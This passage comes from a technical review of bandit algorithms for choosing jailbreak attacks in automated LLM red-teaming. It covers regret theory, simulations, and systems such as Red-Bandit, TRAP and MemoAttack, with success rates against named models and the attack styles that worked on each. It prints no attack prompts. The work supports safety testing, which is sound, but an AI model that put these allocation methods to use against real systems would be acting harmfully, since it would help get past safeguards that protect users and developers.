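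The other theorem holds even if an adversary sorts the templates into families in whatever way hurts the policy most. The bound for a variant of HUCBC is still logarithmic, but its main term for an inferior family is 64r log T/Δ² attempts, where Δ is now the gap between the best template overall and the best one in that family. The constant r comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári's work on UCT, and Bouneffouf and colleagues give no value for it. If r were 1, the limit in the running example would be about 14,700 attempts per inferior family at T = 10,000. Bouneffouf and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are much larger than in their other bound, but note that actual regret may be far lower.

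The logarithmic rate itself is in doubt. The theorem requires each family's average success rate to converge and its results to stay close to their expected value with very high probability. Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that a UCB policy's results meet these "drift conditions". In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) found that this argument assumes a kind of independence that does not hold, and they call the proof of Kocsis and Szepesvári's main result "incorrect as stated". The proof needs the probability of an unusually bad run to fall exponentially, but earlier research on UCB had shown that it falls only polynomially, even for arms with fixed rates.

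Bouneffouf and colleagues' martingale inequality does not fill this gap. It keeps a family's successes close to the sum of the success rates of the templates played, but that sum also depends on luck, because a policy may spend a long time on a weak template before it finds the good one. Their logarithmic bound for arbitrary families is therefore best treated as unproven.

Shah and colleagues repair the UCT analysis by widening the allowance for a node with *s* visits from a multiple of √(log t / s) to a multiple of t^(1/4)/√s. They prove that the average reward approaches the best possible value with an error of order 1/√T, which corresponds to a total loss of order √T. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) repeats their objection to the original proof and also uses polynomial allowances. For a red-teamer, the wider allowance would require many more attempts. At attempt 10,000,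 a family with 100 attempts has an allowance of at least 1.0, so its index is at least as high as any possible success rate, and the policy has almost no basis for rejecting it. Orseau and Munos calculated a delay of more than 10^100 attempts in a 25-level tree for the same allowance, apart from a constant.

A policy can satisfy a logarithmic regret bound and still perform poorly for a long time at first. Coquelin and Munos write UCT's regret as O(N₀ + log T), where N₀ is the length of an initial phase in which the policy may follow the wrong branch. N₀ does not depend on T, so it doesn't affect the long-run rate, but it can be larger than any realistic budget.

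A long delay is also possible with only two levels. Jedor and colleagues note that if the best template has an unlucky start and the second-best template overall is in another family, the policy makes about log T attempts with the best template's family but only about log log T with the template itself, ignoring constants. For a trillion attempts, log log T is only 3.3.

A flat policy avoids this problem. Coquelin and Munos prove that, with high probability, the regret of a version of flat UCB stays within a fixed limit however long the run. But with the running example's 100 templates and 95% confidence, that limit is about 207,000 lost successes, so the guarantee is useless until the budget exceeds a million attempts.

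### Guarantees at red-teaming budgets

Sorting templates into families brings the long-run formulas closer to realistic budgets. The table gives the leading term of TSC's bound for two versions of the best family, one with all ten templates at a success rate of 0.30 and one with nine of them at 0.20.

| Budget T | All ten at 0.30 | Nine at 0.20 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 107 | 580 | 200 |
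| 5,000 | 132 | 716 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 143 | 774 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 178 | 967 | 20,000 |

With equal success rates, the regret bound drops below the largest possible loss after about 480 attempts, compared with 6,800 for a flat policy. With nine templates at 0.20, it takes about 3,400 attempts. A team with a budget of 1,000 attempts therefore gets a meaningful bound only if the templates in its best family have nearly the same success rate.

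Even the figure of 107 is not a firm limit. The theorem behind it also includes a log log T term, which raises the figure to 137 at T = 1,000, and a constant that Carlsson and colleagues do not calculate. At this budget, that constant could be larger than the rest of the bound.

Jedor and colleagues give every constant in the bound for their own policy, CATSE. In the version with a known threshold, CATSE plays every template in turn until some family clears the threshold, and once only one family does, it uses UCB within that family. The number of successes lost while finding the right family does not grow with T, so in the long run this version should beat every other policy in the running example. But with a threshold of 0.20, one of the fixed terms in its bound is about 531,000 lost successes. A run would need more than 2.6 million attempts before it could lose that many, so the bound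 is uninformative for shorter runs.

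## How much faster clustered policies are in experiments

The long-run formulas give little guidance for budgets of a few thousand attempts, but a simulation can measure regret at any budget. Carlsson and colleagues, Jedor and colleagues, and Gore and Chaporkar all simulated clustered policies without using a language model. Each arm was a random number generator with a fixed average reward, so there was no judge that could make mistakes and no request that could vary. All three papers show regret in graphs without tables of values, so the direction of an effect is clearer than its size.

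### Families that satisfy strong dominance

Carlsson and colleagues first simulated clusters that satisfy strong dominance. The best arm always had a success rate of 0.60, and every inferior cluster had a width of 0.10. The width of the best cluster and its separation from the others could vary. With both at 0.10, for example, rates ran from 0.50 to 0.60 in the best cluster and from 0.30 to 0.40 elsewhere. They varied one feature at a time and ran TSC and flat Thompson sampling for 3,000 attempts, with 50 random seeds per setting.

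TSC's regret fell as the separation between clusters grew and rose as the best cluster became wider, as its regret bound predicts. The flat policy's regret grew in proportion to the total number of arms, while TSC's grew with the number of clusters and the number of arms in the best cluster.

TSC lost its advantage when the best cluster held a large share of all the arms, because it still has to compare the arms in that cluster one by one. If 60 of a team's 100 templates are role-plays and role-play is the best family, TSC can reject only the other 40 templates as groups.

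### Families that violate it

Real families will rarely satisfy strong dominance, so Carlsson and colleagues also violated it in the simulation that clusters arms by a random position x between 0 and 1. Each arm's success rate is ½(sin 13x sin 27x + 1). This curve has several peaks, the highest at a success rate of about 0.98 and the next at 0.93, so several clusters contain good arms.

The experiments compared TSC with two other clustered policies, UCBC and TSMax, and with flat UCB and flat Thompson sampling. They used two instances, one with 100 arms in 10 clusters and one with 1,000 arms in 32 clusters, with 100 random seeds for each. TSC had the lowest regret on both, and its lead was much larger with 1,000 arms.

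The larger instance also has much narrower clusters. If the clusters divide the positions evenly, the one centred on the highest peak contains rates from about 0.54 to 0.98 when there are ten clusters, but only from about 0.92 to 0.98 when there are 32. The comparison therefore changes both the number of arms and the quality of the grouping, so it cannot separate their effects. The smaller instance gives better evidence that TSC tolerates a family with a wide range of success rates.

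TSC did worse than flat Thompson sampling when the grouping carried no information. Carlsson and colleagues tested this by giving 50 arms random success rates between 0 and 1 and dividing them into ten clusters, with 25 random seeds. TSC's advantage elsewhere therefore depends on the clusters, not just on exploring less.

A different clustered policy failed a similar check. In *Structure, Not Belief*, Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala (2026) modified Thompson sampling so that arms in the same cluster tend to get high or low draws together. Their policy plays three or five arms per round. Over 2,500 rounds on simulated arms, it cut regret by 13.9% when the clusters grouped arms by true success rate, and by 13.8% when the clusters were random. Ordinary Thompson sampling with 40% less random variation in its draws cut regret by 27.1%, so on these arms the benefit came from exploring less. After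 25,000 rounds, the reductions had shrunk to about 3% for the clustered policy and 1% for Thompson sampling with less variation.

The same policy reduced regret by 41% over 10,000 rounds of news recommendation, using clusters from a language model. Kakaria and colleagues attribute that result to real similarities among the articles. An improvement over a flat policy does not by itself prove that the families are useful, so a team testing a clustered policy should also run it with shuffled families.

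### Deeper trees

Carlsson and colleagues found that extra levels help HTS most when there are many arms and the tree is well ordered. They drew success rates at random between 0.10 and 0.80, sorted the arms by rate, merged them into a balanced binary tree and ran HTS for 3,000 attempts. A red-teamer could not build this tree without already knowing the templates' success rates.

A less favourable test used the curve with several peaks again, this time with 5,000 arms in 15 clusters. Each cluster was split into 15 smaller ones, and those were split again. HTS did slightly better than TSC, and both beat UCT.

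The deep tree shows what can go wrong for HTS and UCT, which kept losing reward on it at a steady rate while TSC did not. It has 500 arms, each at a random position in a square, and an arm's success rate depends on how close it is to three narrow strips. One vertical strip adds at most 0.50 to the rate, while a second vertical strip and a horizontal one add at most 0.20 each. The best arms have rates near 0.70 and lie where the horizontal strip crosses the strongest vertical one. Arms far from all three strips almost never succeed. Branches near the top of the tree can therefore contain both excellent and useless arms. The runs lasted 20,000 attempts, with 25 random seeds, and TSC used 20 clusters.

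HTS, which uses the full tree, had lower regret than TSC on a gentler curve, in a test with 50 arms whose rates lay between about 0.43 and 0.73 and 25,000 attempts. Nearby arms had similar rates in both tests, but only on the gentler curve were rates fairly uniform within the larger branches.

### The cost of finding the right family

Jedor and colleagues tested policies that look for a dominant family. They ran each policy for 10,000 attempts and averaged the results over 100 runs. The rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, which is closer to the scores from a judge that grades answers than to the results from one that passes or fails them.

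The first scenario has five families of five arms. The arms in the best family have average scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and those in each of the other families have averages of 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. When the policies were given the information that one family strongly dominated but not the threshold, the regret of CATSE and Murphy sampling eventually grew at about the same rate, slightly more slowly than UCT's. But CATSE's total regret was much higher because it first plays every arm in turn until it can eliminate all but one family.

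The scores and CATSE's elimination rule allow a rough estimate of the loss from this search. One pass through the 25 arms loses 32.5 points compared with playing the best arm every time. If each arm's results matched its average, CATSE would need about 13 passes to eliminate the inferior families and would lose about 420 points. The long-run formula for a flat policy gives a loss of 387 points for the entire run. Searching this carefully for the right family can therefore lose about as many points as ignoring the families.

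CATSE did better when given the threshold, with lower regret than both flat UCB and UCT. For that version, Jedor and colleagues also improved the search by favouring arms close to clearing the threshold instead of taking arms in strict turn. Even so, a red-teamer with 100 templates would need 100 attempts for each full pass, so ten passes would use up a budget of 1,000 attempts.

UCT has no separate search phase, and it did well early in the first scenario. It did poorly in the second, which has five families of ten arms and only first-order dominance. The best family has one arm with an average of 5, five with 4, three with 3 and one with 2. Each of the other families has one arm with 4.5, eight with 3 and one with 0. The arms with the next-highest averages after the best arm are all in other families, so an unlucky start for the best arm can cause the long delay described earlier. CATSE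 and Murphy sampling, which use the ordering of the families, both beat UCT and the flat policies in this scenario.

This scenario also does not meet the condition under which a policy using MEAN avoids a long delay. The best family's average is 3.6, which is 1.4 below its best arm, but that arm is only 0.5 above the best arm in the other families.

### Six arms and a million attempts

Gore and Chaporkar compared Clus-UCB with KL-UCB and with two-level versions of KL-UCB that score clusters by MEAN or MAX. They averaged results over 48 runs, each with six arms in two clusters and a million attempts. Clus-UCB consistently had lower regret than KL-UCB.

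Grouping can save little even when the families are clearly separated. In one instance, the inferior cluster has rates of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and the best has rates of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. The Lai-Robbins bound for a flat policy is about 78 log T, but 71 log T of this comes from distinguishing the 0.62 arm from the other two in its cluster, which grouping does not reduce. With the width limit of 0.02 used in the simulation, the formula for Clus-UCB lowers the remaining 7.0 log T to 2.7 log T, so the total falls by less than 6%. The saving in the running example is much larger because 90 of its 100 templates are inferior and the templates in the best family are equally good.

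On some instances, the two-level policy had lower regret than Clus-UCB. One plausible reason is that Clus-UCB reduces regret only slightly when the width limit is large relative to the gap between clusters. Another of Gore and Chaporkar's instances has clusters with rates of 0.41 to 0.43 and 0.43 to 0.45, and a width limit of 0.03 for the inferior cluster. By their formula, grouping lowers the regret from that cluster from 53 log T to just 51 log T. A two-level policy doesn't use the limit, so it can still benefit from the difference between the clusters' averages.

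As expected, the version that scores clusters by MEAN did badly when one cluster had success rates of 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69 and the other had 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. If it settled on the 0.69 arm instead of the 0.70 arm, it would lose an average of 0.01 successes per attempt, or 10,000 over a million attempts.

A red-teamer who made 1,000 attempts with the 0.69 template instead of the 0.70 one would lose only ten successes. A flat policy couldn't reliably avoid that loss at this scale either, since the Lai-Robbins formula gives about 39,000 attempts to distinguish the two rates, even with a budget of 10,000. The mistake would be serious if the best template had a rate of 0.95. Its family would still average only 0.42, and the policy would lose 0.26 successes on every attempt with the 0.69 template.

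### Clustered selection on language models

*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests clustered selection on language models with budgets of 100 to 900 calls, but with harmless instructions. The aim was to find the wording that makes a model most accurate on tasks such as counting objects or finding rhymes. The paper's method, TRIPLE-CLST, groups prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It spends part of the budget finding the best group and the rest finding the best prompt in it. The researchers measured the accuracy of the final prompt, so mistakes during the search counted only if they affected which prompt was chosen.

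In one comparison, GPT-3.5 generated 30 candidate prompts for each of 12 tasks, and each selection method had 150 calls. Splitting the calls evenly among the prompts gave an average accuracy of 0.59. A flat method that gradually eliminated weak prompts reached 0.66, and the clustered method, TRIPLE-CLST, reached 0.71, beating the flat method on 11 of the 12 tasks. The improvement depends on prompts with similar embeddings performing similarly, which Shi and colleagues observed in their clusters.

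The clustered method's advantage shrank as the budget grew. With 300 calls, the flat method improved on even division by 9.7% and the clustered method by 13.5%. With 600 calls, the clustered method's gain was about 8%, and with 900, all the methods performed about equally well because all could find the best prompts. With 150 prompts and only 100 calls, a flat method cannot try every prompt, but a clustered one can still choose among groups.

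*Query Decomposition for RAG* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a system that breaks a research question into a tree of smaller questions and retrieves documents for them. With a small budget, using the tree improved results by 20% to 32%, depending on the policy. The gains converged as the budget increased.

### How simulated runs compare with red-team budgets

Red-teaming studies often state their budgets per request or per task. *TRACE* (2026) lists published attack methods that allow three to six attempts per harmful behaviour, and *SIR* (2026) allows ten runs per task when testing agents that operate a computer. *MT-JailBench* (2026) includes attacks with up to 50 interactions. More attempts on the same request do not always help much. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), doubling the limit from 10 to 20 attempts brought little further success against two of the weaker targets.

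For a policy that carries its learning from one request to the next, the total number of attempts matters more than the number per request. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses 100 test requests and allows up to five attempts on each, so a run has at most 500 attempts. Runs are shorter in practice because the policy moves on once an attack succeeds. Against GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling with past success rates averaged 2.53 attempts per request. This comes to about 250 attempts in total, or an average of roughly eight for each of the 30 attacks.

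*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger campaign, using flat policies to choose among 70 attacks, with 9,036 requests for exploration and another 1,239 for testing. The table compares attempts per arm in these studies and in the simulations.

| Experiment | Arms | Attempts | Attempts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore and Chaporkar | 6 | 1,000,000 | 167,000 |
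| Carlsson and colleagues, gentle curve | 50 | 25,000 | 500 |
| Jedor and colleagues, strong dominance | 25 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Jedor and colleagues, first-order dominance | 50 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Shukla and colleagues, exploration | 70 | 9,036 | 129 |
| Carlsson and colleagues, 500-arm tree | 500 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Shukla and colleagues, test requests only | 70 | 1,239 | 18 |
| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* | 30 | at most 500 | at most 17 |
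| Running example | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shi and colleagues, smaller pool | 30 | 150 | 5 |

Gore and Chaporkar's runs are long enough to separate arms whose success rates differ by 0.01. No red-team campaign of the size considered here could do that, so their results are mainly a check on the long-run theory. Carlsson and colleagues' runs of 3,000 attempts are closer to a real campaign.

Shukla and colleagues found that success rates rose with exploration. Without the exploration phase, the policies had to learn from the 1,239 test requests alone, and their success rates dropped sharply. At about 18 attempts per attack, a flat policy was still using many of its attempts to learn which attacks worked. Shi and colleagues saw clustering help at 5 to 20 calls per prompt, so a red-team campaign of that size has the most to gain from families whose members succeed at similar rates.

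## How red-teaming systems group attacks and allocate attempts

Several red-teaming systems use bandit policies on real language models, and most of them let one attack's result affect how often they try related attacks. None of the systems assumes that attacks in a family have equal success rates, so their results do not test that assumption. Depending on the system, an arm may be a single known jailbreak, a writing style, or a path through a tree of strategies.

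### A separate record for each attack

In the study by Shukla and colleagues, each of the 70 arms is a known jailbreak that rewrites any harmful request in a fixed way. Their policies share no information between jailbreaks, so the study is a useful baseline for systems that do. After an exploration phase, Thompson sampling gained 37% over choosing jailbreaks at random. It also found weaknesses specific to one target. Against the smaller version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it reached a success rate of 49%, while a jailbreak that was among the best on other targets reached only 6%.

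The study also gives an idea of how much grouping could help. One of its policies receives the results of all 70 jailbreaks on each request, which takes 70 times as many queries. When the exploration requests covered different subjects from the test requests, this policy averaged 86.2%, while Thompson sampling, which receives one result per request, averaged 84.6%. Grouping the jailbreaks could therefore have added very little with thousands of exploration requests. Without an exploration phase, performance dropped sharply for every policy except the one with complete results, so sharing results between related jailbreaks might reduce that drop.

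Sharing evidence between requests does not always help, though. Three other policies in the study use an embedding of the request to predict which jailbreak will work on it, so results from one request affect the predictions for similar ones. In the same test they averaged 69.7%, 54.1% and 47.2%, all well below ordinary Thompson sampling. Shukla and colleagues are not sure why, but suspect that the embeddings and the prediction method work badly together.

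### One record for a whole style

In Red-Bandit, by Ziakas and colleagues, each of the ten arms is a style such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. Each style has a small add-on, trained to make the language model Mistral-7B write prompts in that style. At each attempt, the policy picks a style, Mistral-7B uses that style's add-on to write a new prompt for the harmful request, and the target answers. The safety classifier Llama Guard gives a reward of 1 if the answer is unsafe, and the policy adds the result to the style's record.

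A style is in effect a family with complete pooling, since all its prompts share one record. The policy never chooses between prompts within a style, so their success rates can differ as long as the average rate of the prompts that the add-on writes stays stable. As with any complete pooling, the policy cannot learn which kind of role play works best.

Ziakas and colleagues compared UCB with epsilon-greedy, a policy that picks the attack style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. They used 104 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. With ten attempts, a request counts as broken if any of them succeeds. The table gives the percentage of requests broken.

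| Target | Epsilon-greedy, 1 attempt | UCB, 1 attempt | Epsilon-greedy, 10 attempts | UCB, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.2 | 63.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4 | 33.7 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6 | 30.8 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2 | 24.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 29.8 | 85.6 | 93.3 |

With one attempt per request, epsilon-greedy did better than UCB on five of the six targets. UCB spreads its attempts over more styles, so it succeeds less often on the first attempt but has more variety when any of ten attempts can succeed. But with ten attempts, it leads by more than three requests only on GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, where a classifier judged the answers, epsilon-greedy was ahead at ten attempts on five of six targets. The results do not establish that either policy is better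 for this purpose.

Choosing the attack style well matters less when the attacks in every style are well written. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request, the bandit raised the success rate from 38.5% to 50.9% when the model writing the attacks had no extra training. With the trained add-ons, it raised the rate from 55.8% to 58.7%, a difference of about three requests.

The most-used attack style varies by target. Epsilon-greedy spent 75.7% of its attempts against Llama 3.1 8B on hypothetical questions, 71.3% of those against GPT-3.5 Turbo on uncommon dialects, and 45.8% of those against GPT-4o on slang. Ziakas and colleagues treat these shares as a diagnosis of each model's weaknesses, but the most-used style also depends on the policy. UCB used historical scenarios most against all three OpenAI models. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it spent 34.7% of its attempts on historical scenarios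 and only 10.3% on uncommon dialects.

The share of attempts that epsilon-greedy gives each attack style is especially doubtful evidence of a target's weaknesses. Every style except the one with the highest success rate so far gets about 1% of the attempts, or roughly ten in a run of 1,040, so a good style with unlucky early results can keep getting few attempts. A team can better identify a target's weaknesses by comparing success rates from similar numbers of attempts.

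MemoAttack, the system in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also keeps one record for many prompts. It stores reusable "skills", each with a template and an explanation of why it should work. During the run, it creates new skills and retires weak ones. If a new skill means nearly the same as an old one, the system merges them and keeps later results in a single record.

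Merging two attacks treats them as interchangeable, which is close to assuming that they have the same success rate. However, the system merges only near-duplicates, which it identifies by meaning without checking that they succeed equally often.

MemoAttack uses a form of Thompson sampling with two Beta distributions per skill. One describes how often the skill brings the target closer to a harmful answer, and the other describes how often it gets one. The system draws a value from each, adds them with fixed weights and adjusts the total for the current state of the attack. Over 400 requests against Qwen3.5, the 50-request moving average of attempts per request fell from 19.74 to 10.92. This drop reflects everything the system learned, including better skills, so it does not measure the benefit of pooling.

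### Passing results up a tree

*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) arranges 164 attack strategies in a tree with 11 families and up to four levels. Language models proposed the groups from the strategies' descriptions, and the researchers reviewed the groups. Each arm is a path from the root to one strategy. After choosing an arm, the system turns its strategy into a prompt, often borrowing wording from an earlier successful attack.

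The policy is a gradient bandit, which does not estimate success rates. At each node of the tree it keeps a number H for every branch, called a preference, and chooses branch *a* with probability

π_a = exp(H_a) / Σ exp(H_b),

where the sum runs over all the branches at that node. One time in ten it picks a branch at random instead. After an attempt with reward R, it changes the preference of the chosen branch *a* and of every other branch *c* at the node:

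- H_a increases by 0.1 × (R − B) × (1 − π_a).
- H_c decreases by 0.1 × (R − B) × π_c.

B is a baseline, so the chosen branch becomes more likely if the reward is above B and less likely if it is below. The baseline is a partially pooled estimate. After *n* visits to a node, it gives a weight of n/(n + 8) to that node's average reward and the rest to the average for the whole run. The choice of strategy receives the full reward, and each level above receives 0.85 times as much as the level below.

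Suppose 36 strategies form six families of six, all preferences are zero, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 with a baseline of zero. The table shows how one update changes the probability of choosing each strategy, leaving out the random choices.

| Strategy | Before | After, with the tree | After, with a flat policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one just tried | 2.78% | 3.24% | 3.06% |
| Each of its five siblings | 2.78% | 2.93% | 2.77% |
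| Each strategy in another family | 2.78% | 2.74% | 2.77% |

After a strategy gets a good result, the tree policy is more likely to choose its siblings, and the flat policy is slightly less likely to. A bad result does the opposite. The tree policy therefore relies on strategies being more alike within a family than across families, but their success rates don't have to be equal or even close. It can still learn a strong preference for one strategy over its siblings.

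The reward also differs from a success rate. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a success. The main part of the reward is 20 points for a score of 6 and 26 for a score of 7. The system adds bonuses for early success and variety, subtracts penalties for refusals, and then rescales the total against recent rewards. It can therefore come to favor a family of attacks that often scores just below 7 but never succeeds.

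The judge's score also depends partly on the prompt. Its checks can mark down attacks that reverse the text of a request, even if the target's answer is readable and harmful. The policy could then learn to avoid a family of attacks that works.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh tested the tree against flat selection with the same 36 strategies and the same store of past attacks. Each policy had up to ten attempts on each of 52 harmful requests. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of broken requests:

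| Target | Tree | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 48 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51 | 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 0 |

Excluding GPT-OSS-120B, which neither policy broke, the tree succeeded on 247 of 312 requests and the flat policy on 241. Four of the tree's five wins are by a single request. When the researchers repeated their main test on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, the result varied by three requests out of 30, so chance could easily explain most of these differences. The comparison also counts only how many requests each policy broke within ten attempts, so a tree that found successful strategies sooner could have the same score.

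Borrowing from past attacks had a much larger effect on some targets. With all 164 strategies, it raised the success rate on GPT-4o mini from 23.1% to 61.5%.

The order of the families also changed with the target. Among the eight families the policy used most, obfuscation ranked first on DeepSeek-V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preferences learned on one target may therefore be a poor starting point for another.

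Organizing attack strategies in a tree can help even if the system doesn't share results between them. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) attacks models that accept images as well as text, and uses a language model rather than a bandit policy to decide whether to refine an old strategy or invent a new one. With a tree of up to 15 strategies, the system broke GPT-4o on 87.6% of requests, compared with 71.8% when the strategies were in a flat list. The gains were 4.2 percentage points on Gemma 3 27B and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

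This system records a success rate for each strategy but not for each family. Li and colleagues found that the strategies in the tree were more varied. They attribute this to the family headings, which lead the language model to propose ideas unlike the existing ones. The tree produced better arms, which is a different benefit from learning faster about a fixed set of arms.

### Sharing results between similar texts

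*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* does without families. An arm is a harmful request combined with one or more tactics, and an attacker model turns the combination into a prompt. With 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, there are about 672 million combinations even with one tactic each. A run has 10,000 attempts, so a separate record for each arm would be useless. Each attempt instead has five steps:

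1. The program draws 500 combinations at random.
2. It describes each one by 20 numbers, ten for the meaning of the request and ten for that of the tactic.
3. A small neural network with 2,201 parameters predicts the reward of each combination and how uncertain that prediction is.
4. The program draws a random value for each combination from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and plays the one with the highest draw.
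5. The judge gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the network adjusts its parameters.

The system uses neural Thompson sampling. A success raises the predictions for combinations with similar meanings, and the effect generally weakens as the meanings become less similar. The method assumes that combinations with similar meanings have similar success rates. This assumption resembles a width limit, but the system doesn't set a limit or divide combinations into families.

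The variance of a prediction is

λ × Σ g_i² / U_i,

where the sum runs over the network's parameters and g_i measures how strongly parameter *i* affects the prediction. U_i starts at λ and grows by g_i² after each attempt. For a parameter with g_i = 1, the term starts at 1 whatever the value of λ. After one similar attempt it falls to 0.5 if λ is 1, but to about 0.01 if λ is 0.01. A low λ therefore makes the policy confident very quickly, and it explores less.

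The paper compares a high λ (1) and a low λ (0.1 or 0.01) with WildTeaming, an earlier method that combines requests and tactics at random. The table shows how many of 10,000 attempts succeeded and, in brackets, how many different requests those successes covered.

| Target | Random combination | High λ | Low λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
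| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama 3 70B, the low-λ policy had five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 22% more requests, so it succeeded about four times on each request it covered. Its successful attacks were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.352, against 0.262 for random combination (identical texts score 1). The high-λ policy had 77% more successes than random combination and covered 53% more requests, with an average similarity of 0.265.

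The policy learned faster and succeeded more often with embeddings trained to place texts of similar meaning close together than with embeddings from BERT, an older language model without that training. This suggests that similarity of meaning helps predict success. This comparison is a weaker check than shuffling the families, because BERT's embeddings also partly reflect meaning.

After the run against Llama 3 70B, the researchers clustered the high-λ policy's successes and found 14 groups of requests and nine of tactics. Mental health accounted for 23.6% of the successful requests, and fraud and cybercrime for 18.0%. The largest groups of tactics were fictional framing (30.8%) and role play (26.7%). These percentages are not success rates, since a group can have a large share of the successes because the policy tried it often. Without the failures, nobody can tell whether the members of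 a group succeed equally often.

Shi and colleagues directly compared fixed clusters with gradual sharing, though with harmless instructions. They tested TRIPLE-CLST, which clusters prompts first, against a method that uses no clusters and predicts a prompt's accuracy from its embedding. Across seven combinations of model, number of prompts and budget, the method without clusters had the better average rank in four and TRIPLE-CLST in three.

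Both outperformed NeuralUCB, a neural bandit policy similar to the one in *Adaptive Instruction Composition*, in all seven. Shi and colleagues argue that such policies have the wrong objective for this task because they optimize performance on every attempt, when only the final choice matters.

### Many successes, one best attack or many different failures

A red-team campaign can have at least three aims, and each calls for a different way to divide the attempts.

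Regret is a suitable measure for a team that wants as many successes as possible, for example to collect training data. If the team wants to identify the single most effective attack, the problem is best-arm identification, where failed attempts matter only because they use up the budget. If it wants to find as many different failures as possible, repeated successes with one attack add little.

The first two aims can conflict. Suppose two templates have success rates of 0.30 and 0.25 and the budget is 1,000 attempts. A policy that gives the better template 900 attempts loses five successes, but the results would rank the two correctly only about 86% of the time. Dividing the attempts equally loses 25 successes and raises that figure to 96%. A policy with low regret soon stops testing the template that seems worse, even though more tests of that template would help most to confirm which is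 better.

Shukla and colleagues study both settings. In their "continual" attack, the policy keeps learning while it attacks the test requests, and they measure its regret on those requests. In their "transfer" attack, the policy explores, stops learning and then attacks new requests. They describe this as close to best-arm identification. The match is not exact because most of their policies keep choosing among several jailbreaks instead of settling on one.

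TRIPLE-CLST can use sequential halving to find the single best prompt. This method divides the budget into equal rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one. In the running example, halving all 100 templates with 1,000 attempts takes seven rounds, so each template gets about one attempt in the first round. A template with a success rate of 0.30 has only about a 60% chance of remaining after that round.

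If the method starts by spending 480 attempts on choosing among the ten families, it needs only four rounds, and each family gets 12 attempts in the first round. The best family then survives that round more than 90% of the time. As with MEAN, though, a family with one excellent template and nine poor ones might still be eliminated.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, trying to find the best prompt instead of maximizing total reward during the search helped even without clusters. With 30 prompts and 150 calls, sequential halving, which tries to find the best prompt, chose prompts that were on average about 5% more accurate than those UCB chose on GPT-3.5, and about 6% more accurate on Llama 2.

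A team that wants to find many different failures also has to consider how often its attacks succeed on the same requests. When Shukla and colleagues let their policies try five different jailbreaks on each request, the average share of requests where at least one worked rose as high as 97%. Five attacks from one family could succeed on fewer requests than a more varied set.

The design of the arms can also increase diversity. When *Adaptive Instruction Composition* used three tactics per combination instead of one against Llama 3.3 70B, its low-λ policy had fewer successes (3,711 instead of 5,579), but they covered more distinct requests (2,725 instead of 1,900).

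### Blocking attacks that have already worked

*Adaptive Instruction Composition* also removes a combination from the pool once it succeeds, so each arm can succeed only once. Standard regret compares a policy with one that plays the best arm every time, which is impossible once that arm has been removed. It is fairer to compare the policy with the best possible sequence of different arms, but the regret bounds for ordinary bandits do not apply to that comparison.

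Blocking also makes it necessary to share evidence between attacks, because a success is then useful later only for what it reveals about other attacks. A flat policy can't reuse an arm that has succeeded, so it must choose between arms that have failed and arms it has never tried. It would do little better than choosing at random.

Blocking each template after its first success reduces the value of finding the best family, because a family's size then matters as well as its success rate. In the running example without blocking, a policy that used the best family from the start would average 60 successes in 200 attempts, while trying all the templates in turn would average 24. With blocking, the best family can provide only ten successes. The first policy would reach that limit in about 33 attempts and then have to use templates with a success rate of 0.10, for a total of about 27 successes.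 Trying all the templates in turn would still average about 24.

Blocking combinations that had already succeeded could have had little direct effect in the paper's runs. With 672 million combinations and 500 random candidates per attempt, such a combination would appear among the candidates only about 20 times in 10,000 attempts. The rule also lets the policy reuse a request with a new tactic, which is how the low-λ policy could succeed 4,500 times with 1,052 requests. A team that wants more variety would have to block the request itself or limit how many successes it accepts from each family.

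Stricter blocking would make a family's record misleading if its attacks have different success rates, because the best ones tend to succeed first and leave the pool. Suppose half the templates in a large family have a success rate of 0.60 and half have a rate of 0.10. After one attempt with each, the family's recorded success rate is about 0.35, but the remaining templates have an average rate of only about 0.25.

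## Why attacks in one family can succeed at different rates

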